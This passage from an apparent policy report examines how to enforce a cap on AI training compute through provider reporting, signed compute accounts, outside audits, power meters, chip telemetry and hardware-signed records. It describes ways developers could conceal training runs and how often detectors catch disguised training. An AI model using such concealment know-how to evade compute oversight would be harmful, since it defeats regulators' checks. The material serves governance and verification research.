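Now suppose each provider sends the authority a monthly total, with the customer's tax number and owners. The authority matches the three accounts and adds them up. After the second month, it finds that the customer has used 72% of the cap, more than three weeks before the customer could exceed it. The authority asks the customer what it is using the chips for and compares the answer with the runs the customer has declared. The explanation may well be innocent, since chips at three companies are harder to use together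 than chips in one building. If the customer has declared three separate models, the authority can check each one. If the customer has declared nothing, the authority can order all three providers to suspend service.

The lower trigger of 7 million chip-hours would help even without pooling, because each provider would have had to report the customer on about day 25.

Heim and colleagues are not very worried about customers who split their work among providers. They reason that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer trying to stay under a threshold set just above current models would need more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much compute. This is reassuring if the developer wants ten times the threshold, but under a cap it may want only slightly more than the limit, which would take just three providers. If the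 trigger were set at a tenth of the cap, the developer would again need about ten.

Pooling conflicts with another suggestion from Heim and colleagues, who would consider protecting privacy by letting providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In the example, none of the three providers has such grounds, so the authority can find the problem only if it receives routine totals for customers who look ordinary to each provider.

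### Auditing the totals twice a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a way to produce and check such totals. In its "compute provisioning audits", a provider would gather its allocation logs and billing records, calculate the operations supplied to each customer and compare the sum with the hours it billed. Where it couldn't measure utilisation, it would use a default figure or an estimate based on power use. It would report to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor twice a year.

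The proposed audits would help enforce export controls. The government might let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it limited how much compute it sold to certain customers, and auditors would check whether it had complied. The paper rates the audits' effectiveness as medium and expects them to need an information-sharing system among providers. It also notes that no accreditation scheme for auditors exists yet.

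The method would transfer easily to a domestic cap, but a six-month schedule would be too slow, because 100,000 chips supply 438 million chip-hours in that time, enough to reach the cap six times. Regulators would need monthly or weekly totals for warning, and audits could then test whether providers had reported them honestly. For example, an auditor could compare a provider's reports with its revenue, because a provider that hid 25 million chip-hours would also have to explain about $50 million in payments.

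### Developers that supply their own compute

These measures don't work for a developer that owns its data centres. It has no cloud provider, and therefore no account or invoices, so the 2024 rule would have had nothing to apply to. This is a large exception. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google trained in its own data centres, and that many other leading developers did the same or had close ties to one provider.

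The law can at least impose the same duties on these companies. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape them by calling its use internal, so a developer's data-centre division would have to report chip-hours for each internal project as if it were a customer. Anyone who signed a false record could be punished, but the company would have a strong motive to make the records agree with its own report of the run.

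The authority would have to look for evidence elsewhere. Chip sellers know how many chips they delivered, and Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of these sales. Combined with the cluster register, this registry would show the maximum amount of computing a company could have done, but not how much it did. Heim and colleagues also propose direct inspections, whistleblower protection and revocable licences. Banking regulators face a similar problem with corporations that own banks, and supervise them more closely.

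Developers tied to a provider by investment are an intermediate case. Examples in 2024 were OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships that January. A provider that has invested in a developer has less reason to report an illegal run, because its stake gains value if the model succeeds. But it is still a separate company with its own staff and records, and it would risk a penalty itself. An independent provider also has a conflict of interest, since reporting a customer may mean losing a contract worth more than $100 million.

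An investor may pay for its stake partly in credits for its own computing service. In the proposed rule, Commerce gave this as an example of a reportable transaction, provided the investor had reason to believe that a foreign company would use the credits to train a covered model. A domestic rule should also treat credits as purchases, and it should require providers to disclose their stakes in customers so that the authority knows which totals to audit first.

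### Objections to the duty

**Privacy and surveillance.** The 2024 rule would have made providers collect personal details from every foreign customer, even those renting a single small server. Heim and colleagues report criticism that the rule would threaten privacy, hurt American competitiveness and do little against cyberattacks. They reply that a duty limited to very large AI workloads would mostly affect a few corporations, whose data has less protection under privacy law than personal data. The provider would not need to read anything the customer stored.

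The reply is convincing for individuals but less so for companies. A database of every large customer's chip-hours would reveal when each developer was training and roughly how much it was spending, which its rivals would want to know. Governments might misuse the data too. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to gain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and they worry that such powers make foreign customers distrust American providers. A statute should allow the totals to be used only to enforce the cap, punish leaks and require the authority to delete old records.

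When Commerce first asked for comments on customer identification in 2021, companies told it that compliance would be expensive. For comparison, US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to Egan and Heim. Compliance would burden small cloud providers most, and *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade group i2Coalition, describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. Commerce responded by letting providers adapt their programmes to their size and risks.

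A duty that starts at 7 million chip-hours would spare most small providers, because few of their customers spend $14 million a year. Compliance would cost more under a lower cap. With a cap of 10²⁴ operations and a trigger at a tenth of that, the duty would start at about 69,000 chip-hours, or $139,000, and providers might have to check thousands of ordinary businesses.

Some companies that wrote to the Commerce Department doubted that identity checks would stop skilled criminals. The experience of banks partly supports this doubt. Egan and Heim describe how customers avoided reports on cash transactions above $10,000 by splitting them into smaller ones, until Congress made that a crime. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. A compute authority would have far fewer providers and large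 customers to watch than banking regulators do, but it too would probably have to punish one provider before the others took the duty seriously.

Know-your-customer duties could cost American cloud providers business if foreign customers move to providers in countries with looser rules. For this reason, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported customer identification but wanted Commerce to delay monitoring AI training until allies had adopted matching rules (*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*). Egan and Heim also favour coordination with allies, but expect an American scheme to have considerable influence on its own because American companies own so much of the world's cloud capacity.

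This objection is less serious for a duty covering American customers. They couldn't avoid the duty by switching to another American provider, and the cap itself could apply to their training abroad, though the authority would find that harder to check. The largest developers would more likely respond by renting less and building more of their own data centres. If the law imposed lighter duties on owners than on cloud providers, it would encourage this shift, and the authority would have no independent record of training runs in those data centres.

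## Signed compute accounts and outside audits

Even when a developer trains in its own data centres, the authority can make it account for every chip-hour its hardware could have supplied. A senior officer signs the account and an outside auditor checks it. If these accounts are as accurate as their proponents hope, they could rule out a secret run above the cap over 90 days at a company with 100,000 chips, but not at one with a million.

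### From a report to an attestation

Outsiders can rarely check what AI companies publish about themselves. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the material released with them. A compute total published without supporting records would be at least as hard to check.

An attestation adds two signatures. A named officer of the company would state that the account lists every chip the company owned or rented, that the totals follow the legal counting method, and that no training run above the approval threshold is missing. The auditor would sign a separate statement saying whether the evidence supports the officer's statement and how deeply the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead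 auditors have to sign their findings.

The signatures matter only if signing a false account has consequences. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute among uses, through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, where the penalties are small, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect the duty to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board will want to be sure they aren't lying.

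They also describe three risks that would remain: executives might lie anyway, employees might conceal work from their leadership, and a company might gradually adopt classifications that favour it without anyone explicitly lying. A law could reduce the last two risks by requiring the officer to make reasonable enquiries before signing and to vouch for each doubtful category separately. An officer who had made no enquiries could then not plead ignorance.

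### How compute accounting works

The account starts from what the hardware could have done, which the authority can largely establish from the cluster register, sales records and cloud invoices. The rest is subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − idle chip-hours − chip-hours matched to logged work

Suppose a developer owns 80,000 chips and rents another 20,000 for 90 days. Its account might look like this:

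| Entry | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | 172.8 million | Cluster register, sales records |
| Rented chips | 43.2 million | Cloud provider's invoices |
| **Total supply** | **216 million** | |
| Idle | 15.1 million | Maintenance and power records |
| Serving customers | 90 million | Usage logs, customer billing |
| One approved training run | 60 million | Application, training logs |
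| Experiments and other logged work | 37.9 million | Job logs |
| **Unexplained** | **13 million** | |

At the usual 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours could have supplied about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the cap. But the approved run used 8.6 × 10²⁵, so if the developer had used those hours to extend it, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is over the legal cap. An auditor should therefore add the operations those hours could have supplied to the largest declared run's total before comparing it with the cap.

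Auditors need to check the idle entry as closely as the others, because overstating idle time would hide work just as well as leaving a job out of the log. The log also has to record which type of chip each job used. University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a usage page for one research cluster, reports 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date but notes that the software recorded only that a job used a GPU, not which model. This makes its estimate of what the work would have cost to rent uncertain, and it would make a count of operations uncertain too.

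### The procedure that Dean and Larsen propose

Dean and Larsen belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it. Their procedure, published in November 2026, has four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company keeps a database of everything its chips do, in GPU-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, on what type of chip and when. Research jobs also point to their code and data, to any jobs or AI agents they started, and to the agent that started them. Entries for customers' requests record the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. They include the conversation itself unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no copy.
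2. **Classification.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate work that makes AI more capable from work that doesn't. The company also estimates idle time, which covers spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities. Projects that used more compute are more likely to be in the sample.
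4. **Verification.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, and another 2% to customer requests that feed back into training. Safety filters and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle.

The categories serve a different kind of limit from a training cap. Larsen and Dean's blog version of the proposal would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year if it began in January 2027. A company with a million chips could obey that limit and still use 1.3 billion chip-hours a year for capabilities research, enough to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations 19 times. A company with 5,000 chips could run training on all of them nonstop for a year without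 reaching the cap.

### What carries over to a cap

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any restriction on AI development needs verified accounts of compute use, including a rule that developers get approval before training. An auditor has to show that the compute it can see was used as the company says, and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. A cap needs both checks, because a company could keep a perfect log of nine data centres and still exceed the cap by training in an unreported tenth.

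The classification would have to change for a cap. Besides whether a job advanced capabilities, the auditor needs to know whether it was part of a training run, which run, and which earlier model the run built on. The links between jobs in Dean and Larsen's log would help, because they let an auditor follow a model from pre-training through later stages. But their procedure puts the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning under "internal inference", alongside evaluations and coding assistants. If the cap counts those attempts, their compute would have to move to the run's total.

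Two-week intervals are also too long for large fleets, since a million chips can reach the cap in just under three days. The public disclosure could stay on its two-week schedule, but the authority needs running totals more often, and these would have to be drawn from the log.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares verifying that chips only run finished models with verifying that training stays below a set number of operations. Lui considers the second arguably harder technically, though it has the advantage of letting some training continue. An auditor working from logs can treat any training job as a violation of a complete ban, but has to add up many lawful jobs correctly to check compliance with a cap.

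Lifland separately objects that limiting only training runs would let researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the accumulated gains could produce a sudden jump when larger runs resumed. The objection is a reason to limit experiments as well, which the same accounts could support, but it doesn't make a cap on individual runs harder to enforce.

### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. The 6% figure is a forecast for a proposed system, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal, but the figure is still useful to test against a cap.

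If the 6% is a share of all chip-hours in the account, how many it represents depends on the size of the fleet and the length of the period.

| Fleet and period | Total chip-hours | 6% of the total | Possible operations | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 90 days | 216 million | 13 million | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 19% |
| 100,000 chips, one year | 876 million | 53 million | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 76% |
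| 1 million chips, 90 days | 2.16 billion | 130 million | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 187% |
| 1 million chips, one year | 8.76 billion | 526 million | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 757% |

For the smaller fleet, the error equals 6,000 chips working continuously, which would take about 16 months to reach the cap. For the larger one, it equals 60,000 chips, which would take 48 days. An account that is 94% accurate is probably good enough for measuring how a company divides its compute. But a cap is a fixed number of operations, so the same percentage error becomes more dangerous as the fleet grows.

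To show that a million chips had not supplied a secret run at the cap over a year, the auditor would have to account for all but 0.8% of the chip-hours. To rule out an unapproved run of 10²⁵ operations, the auditor would have to account for all but 0.08%. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained share could be at most 7.9% for a run at the cap and 0.8% for the smaller run. A lower cap would reduce all of these limits in proportion, and so would higher utilisation. At 60% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, each chip-hour yields three times as many operations, so a 6% error in accounting for the smaller fleet's chip-hours over a year could hide a run above the cap.

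Shorter accounting periods don't solve the problem, because a hidden run can continue from one period to the next. Over two weeks, 6% of the larger fleet's time is only 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, but the auditor has to add up the unexplained hours over the longest plausible run, which an earlier section put at one year.

Separate accounts for each cluster would help more. If the million chips are in ten data centres of 100,000 each, a 6% error at any one site could hide 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations a year, which is below the cap under the standard assumptions. Separate accounts help less where fast connections would let a developer train one model across several sites, and the auditor should treat those sites as one cluster.

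Random sampling can catch some violations that subtraction can't, such as a training job logged as customer service, which leaves no hours unexplained. Suppose an auditor draws 30 entries from the whole log every two weeks, in proportion to compute. On a million chips, a run that reaches the cap in 90 days takes 3.2% of all chip-hours. Each sample then has about a 62% chance of including part of the run, and the chance that at least one of six samples does is 99.7%. The auditor would still have to recognise the entry as training, and no sample can include work that is missing from the log or done on undeclared chips.

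### Why unexplained hours aren't proof of a hidden run

The 13 million unexplained chip-hours in the example could have an ordinary explanation. A logging system might have failed for a weekend, or a technician might have recorded repaired chips as working a few days early. Thousands of small experiments could have lost their labels. Even if all the hours went to real work, they may have been too scattered across buildings and weeks for any single training run to use.

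The unexplained hours therefore give an upper limit on unrecorded work, but only for chips in the inventory and only if the log entries are true. If that limit is below what a forbidden run needs, the auditor can rule out a hidden run under those conditions. Otherwise, the records are too poor to rule one out. An authority that treated every large total of unexplained hours as a violation would mostly punish operators for bad bookkeeping.

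An auditor can learn more from how the missing hours are distributed across chips than from their total. A few unexplained hours on every chip look like rounding errors or unrecorded downtime, but a month with no logged work on eight thousand neighbouring chips would need an explanation quickly, because those chips could have been training one model together.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends testing a verification system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two sides would also agree on a procedure in which the company discloses more at each stage until investigators can attribute a discrepancy to technical error or malice. The essay cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

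Under a cap, the company might first get three days to find the missing entries. The auditor could then examine the job scheduler's records and interview the engineers, and the authority could inspect the site if doubts remained. The deadlines have to be short because a hidden run could still be in progress. The authority could also reasonably make a company with persistently poor records pay for closer monitoring, even if nobody finds a hidden run.

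### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit opinion deserves, since two audits can both end in a favourable opinion after very different amounts of work. They designed the levels for safety and security practices in general, but explain how each would deal with undisclosed training runs.

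| Level | Length | Undisclosed training runs | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Can't detect them | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Can't detect them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Can detect major ones, given adequate compute accounting | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
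| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Can detect even relatively small ones | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one AI system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor also sees compute records, samples of training logs and internal documents, and interviews staff, but assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither level would be enough to police a cap, because neither can detect the most important violation, a company deliberately hiding training compute.

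AAL-3 gives the auditor access to all models, detailed logs and the authority to examine any part of the company. One example conclusion for this level is that compute accounting has confirmed there were no undisclosed runs above the agreed threshold, which is close to what an authority enforcing a cap would want to know. The auditor can reach that conclusion only if the accounting is accurate enough, and a 6% error is too large for a million chips. AAL-3 also assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 removes much of the need for that trust by adding unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and records that chips sign cryptographically.

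The dates for the two higher levels depended on large investments starting soon, so an authority shouldn't plan on having either level next year. Cost is a smaller obstacle. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing 15 companies would cost $75 million, a little over half the rental price of one training run at the cap.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to overlook problems. Brundage and colleagues point out that even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the auditor may expect to lose next year's contract if it gives an unfavourable opinion. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

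The authority enforcing a cap could collect a levy from everyone above the reporting threshold, then assign the auditors and pay them itself. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient firm. The usual rules on conflicts of interest would still apply. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on their former employer's accounts.

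Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence, but a specialist firm with few possible clients could hardly stay below that share. Many experts also hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, as long as someone else leads the audit.

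The auditors need supervision too. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could set standards, inspect audits, impose fines and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also have a second firm repeat part of an audit with the same access. This would be a good test for compute accounts because two competent auditors should arrive at similar totals.

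### Access and trade secrets

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of AI models often get limited access and information, and little time. An auditor who receives only records the company selected can confirm that they are consistent with one another, but not that they are complete. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends giving auditors the same access as privileged employees, though it suggests that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

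Employee-level access would expose valuable secrets, because the log would show what each developer was training and how. An auditor with several clients could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Companies face the same problem when they examine a rival they may buy. They often use a "clean team", whose members see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Compute auditors could work on the company's premises with monitored computers, and different auditors could examine different parts of the business.

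A compute audit can also begin with less sensitive information than a safety audit. To reconcile the totals, the auditor needs chip types, times and job labels, but not the model's weights. The auditor needs code and data only to check sampled jobs and investigate discrepancies. The full report could go to the authority and the company's board, while the public could see a summary and the auditor's signed statement that the summary is fair.

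Customers' privacy is harder to protect without weakening the audit. If a contract forbids the company from keeping conversations, neither the company nor the auditor can read them later to confirm that the chips were serving customers. Billing records and token counts help, and the auditor could also have a sample of the work repeated.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. A statute should go further and treat any part of the account that the company won't let the auditor check as unexplained. In the example above, a developer that withheld its customer-service logs would have 103 million unexplained chip-hours instead of 13 million, and 103 million is more than enough for a training run at the cap.

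### The shortage of auditors

Few people can do this work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the soaring cost of compute are making it harder for researchers to evaluate frontier models. Reading logs is also a large task. When METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's agents and 1.2 million file fragments from their message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR relied on AI to analyse them, spent about $400,000 on it, and still doubted whether the AI's account was accurate.

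Routine compute accounting should be easier than that investigation. Accountants and data-centre engineers can check inventories, invoices and idle time, leaving AI specialists to examine the sampled jobs. Sampling 30 jobs every two weeks at each of 15 companies would produce 11,700 jobs a year. If each job took one specialist a day, the authority would need about 50 specialists. A national programme could manage that number, but it would grow quickly if a lower cap brought in more companies.

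Brundage and colleagues suggest enlarging the pool of auditors by training academic researchers, including graduate students. They also worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest clients, because a small firm could face a lawsuit far larger than its fee. They favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Under a cap, auditors could have the same protection for honest errors in the accounts but remain fully liable if they knowingly sign false ones.

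## Checking reports with power meters, chip data and repeated work

An auditor can add up a company's logs correctly and still miss a training job that someone recorded as customer service. To catch it, the authority needs evidence that the company didn't write. It can measure the electricity the chips use, collect records that the chips sign, or repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, though each check still requires the authority to trust somebody.

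| Check | What it can show | What must be installed | Whom the authority still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | Whether a site or chip is probably training a model | A fast, sealed meter on the site's supply, or a probe on the chip | Whoever guards the meter, and whoever recorded the lawful work used to set its alarm |
| Signed hardware records | Which software ran and, in future designs, how many operations | Security features in the chip, or an added processor in a sealed enclosure | The chip's manufacturer and whoever approves its updates |
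| Re-running | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Storage for copies of the model, and a secure cluster | The cluster's staff and whoever picks the samples |

### Detecting training from a site's power supply

When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate at the same time for a fraction of a second and then exchange results. Their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. When chips are used to answer customers' questions, the questions arrive at irregular times, so the data centre's power draw usually fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

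Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to find that rhythm. A real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so their program tracks a drifting rhythm rather than a fixed frequency. Data centres keep their detailed power measurements private, so the researchers simulated them. In some simulations, one large training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload and eight smaller training jobs for the rest. In the others, serving customers replaced the large run.

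With its alarm set to go off in 1% of five-minute recordings without a large training run, the program detected at least 96% of runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them. The better of two simple fixed-frequency tests caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to about a third. An ordinary billing meter, which records total use over many minutes, would not work. The authority would have to install its own meter, seal it against tampering and set the alarm using recordings from times when it knew the site had no large training run.

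Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding a run. Most did little against their program, but the most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Since a large run lasts for weeks, they combined the results over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. This caught at least 87% of runs under the strongest concealment they tested. For almost all the runs that escaped, watching longer with the same test wouldn't have helped.

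In small-scale training, concealment raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. The form of concealment that most often escaped detection was at the low end of that range, and careful tuning reduced its extra compute to 81%. These experiments used a model with 30 million parameters, more than ten thousand times smaller than the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, so the extra compute could be quite different for a frontier model.

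If the 93% figure held, a run that normally takes 10²⁶ operations would take 1.93 × 10²⁶. It would use 134 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, and 100,000 example chips would need 56 days instead of 29. The developer would have almost twice as many chip-hours to explain in its compute account, and the authority would have about four more weeks to find the run. The meter could make a violation easier to catch even if its alarm failed.

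In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study measuring how often power-based detection wrongly reports training. The October paper gives a false-alarm rate and a detection rate for concealed runs, but only for simulated sites. Its authors based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they designed the customer-service part themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. If real customer service has a steadier rhythm than in the simulation, the true false-alarm rate will be higher. A regulator should therefore run trials at working data centres before acting on these alarms.

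### Why a power meter can't enforce a cap by itself

A cap allows training below the limit. The rhythm of a site's power draw shows that a large training run is probably under way, but not how many operations it has used or whether the authority approved it. At a site with a lawful run, the alarm would go off every day without giving the authority new information. The meter is much more useful at sites whose owners say they only serve customers.

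Scher and Thiergart suggest an additional safeguard that would suit such sites. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when training a model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code, although inspectors would have to monitor the links.

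Total electricity use might seem to offer a way of counting operations, because every operation uses energy:

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and the data, none of which an outside meter can measure. The same amount of energy could therefore be used for very different amounts of computation.

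The same three researchers measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They expressed the hidden computation that a power reading could not rule out as a share of the machine's maximum computation in its declared number format. The worst case was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work could use shorter numbers, which chips process faster. They also constructed a case that hid at least 41%. If the authority could re-run the declared work and observe the chips' settings, the share that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9% at best.

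These percentages can be applied to the example chips, though A100s are older and may behave differently. At full speed, 100,000 example chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

| Share that the meter can't rule out | Operations in 90 days | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 116% | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | 902% |
| 41% | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 319% |
| 5.9% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 46% |

In the best case, combining power readings with re-running could rule out a secret run at the cap over 90 days at this site. At a site with a million chips, even the 5.9% would leave room for more than four such runs. The authority would still need a compute account, which it could check for large errors against electricity bills.

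### Probes on individual chips

Measuring closer to the chip gives a clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it.

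The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a program that had learned only from the other three. The program caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48–88%, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector without using examples of forbidden work. He recorded a chip doing the work its operator had declared, then had a program flag anything that looked different. On the test day, the program detected all 188 bursts of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration, so undeclared scientific computing would also set it off.

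This method depends heavily on the original recording. An incomplete recording may cause constant alarms during lawful work, which makes the mistake obvious, but if the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the recording, spread it over several days and later run known training jobs to check that the alarm still works.

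Both experiments used a single chip. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours, probes on 100 chips would produce about 270 false alarms a day. That rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours. Gargiulo and Kulp add that probes need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. For now, probes seem better suited to checking a few chips at a site the authority already has questions about than to monitoring every chip in the country.

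### Readings from the chips themselves

AI chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and speed. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip for their study *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026). The data came from 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of finished models answering requests or doing similar work, and 185 of other computing, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

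The classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. Its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises when it hadn't learned from examples of them. Disguised training across several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or more. The result for several chips matters more for a cap, because a single chip, in one example, would take nearly 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. However, the largest systems tested had eight chips, and a run near the cap would use thousands.

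The 3.06% false-flag rate applies to recordings of about 30 seconds, so a chip that served customers all day would produce roughly 88 false flags. An authority should therefore look for patterns across many chips and hours. The method protects trade secrets well because the readings don't include the model, its code or its data.

The weakness is that software controlled by the operator normally delivers the readings, and a dishonest operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a reliable system needs three protections:

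- The monitoring program must read the chip's measurements through a route that the operator can't alter.
- The hardware must sign the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the authority.
- The machine must confirm at start-up that the monitoring program is the approved version.

When a developer rents chips, however, the cloud provider usually controls the machines and could use the readings to check the developer's account of what it was doing. If the developer said that 25 million chip-hours had gone to answering users' questions but the readings looked like training, the provider would have good reason to tell the authority.

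### Records that the hardware signs

A digital signature can protect chip records from later changes. The chip holds a secret key that its owner can't read, and uses it to calculate a code from each record. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a system built around such signatures. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". The system would work as follows:

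1. The guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip.
2. It checks the work against a rule or a claim, such as a limit on training operations, and signs the result.
3. The guarantee processors in a cluster combine their results into one statement about the whole run. The statement can confirm that a model took fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the exact total or the code.
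4. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret key, and the chip can no longer sign valid records.

The system could also enforce a cap directly by blocking training above the limit. In one version, a chip would stop working unless it received an approved update about every three months, so whoever controlled the updates could shut down a company's computers. Petrie and colleagues point out that a version limited to verification would give governments no new coercive power. A national authority could reasonably start with the verification-only version, since it can already punish companies through the courts.

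*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that the parts it describes range from available products to designs that would take most of a decade to spread. The simplest part, a signed record of the software loaded onto a chip, uses the confidential computing that some cloud providers already sell. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested signed records with an H200 and found that the checks it added lengthened signing and verification by only about 1%.

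| Part | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Signed records of loaded software | In use. Nvidia's early version covered a single server in April 2025 |
| Changes to the chip's built-in software | Possible on some existing chips, but the manufacturer has to help |
| Seals and cameras that reveal tampering | Available, and fairly simple to adapt from nuclear monitoring |
| Enclosures that respond to tampering | On sale for small security processors, but AI chips produce much more heat |
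| Guarantee processor added to existing chips | A prototype measured power in April 2025. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Guarantee processor built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until these chips replace older ones in frontier AI |
| Secure operation counter inside the chip | Still needed research in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

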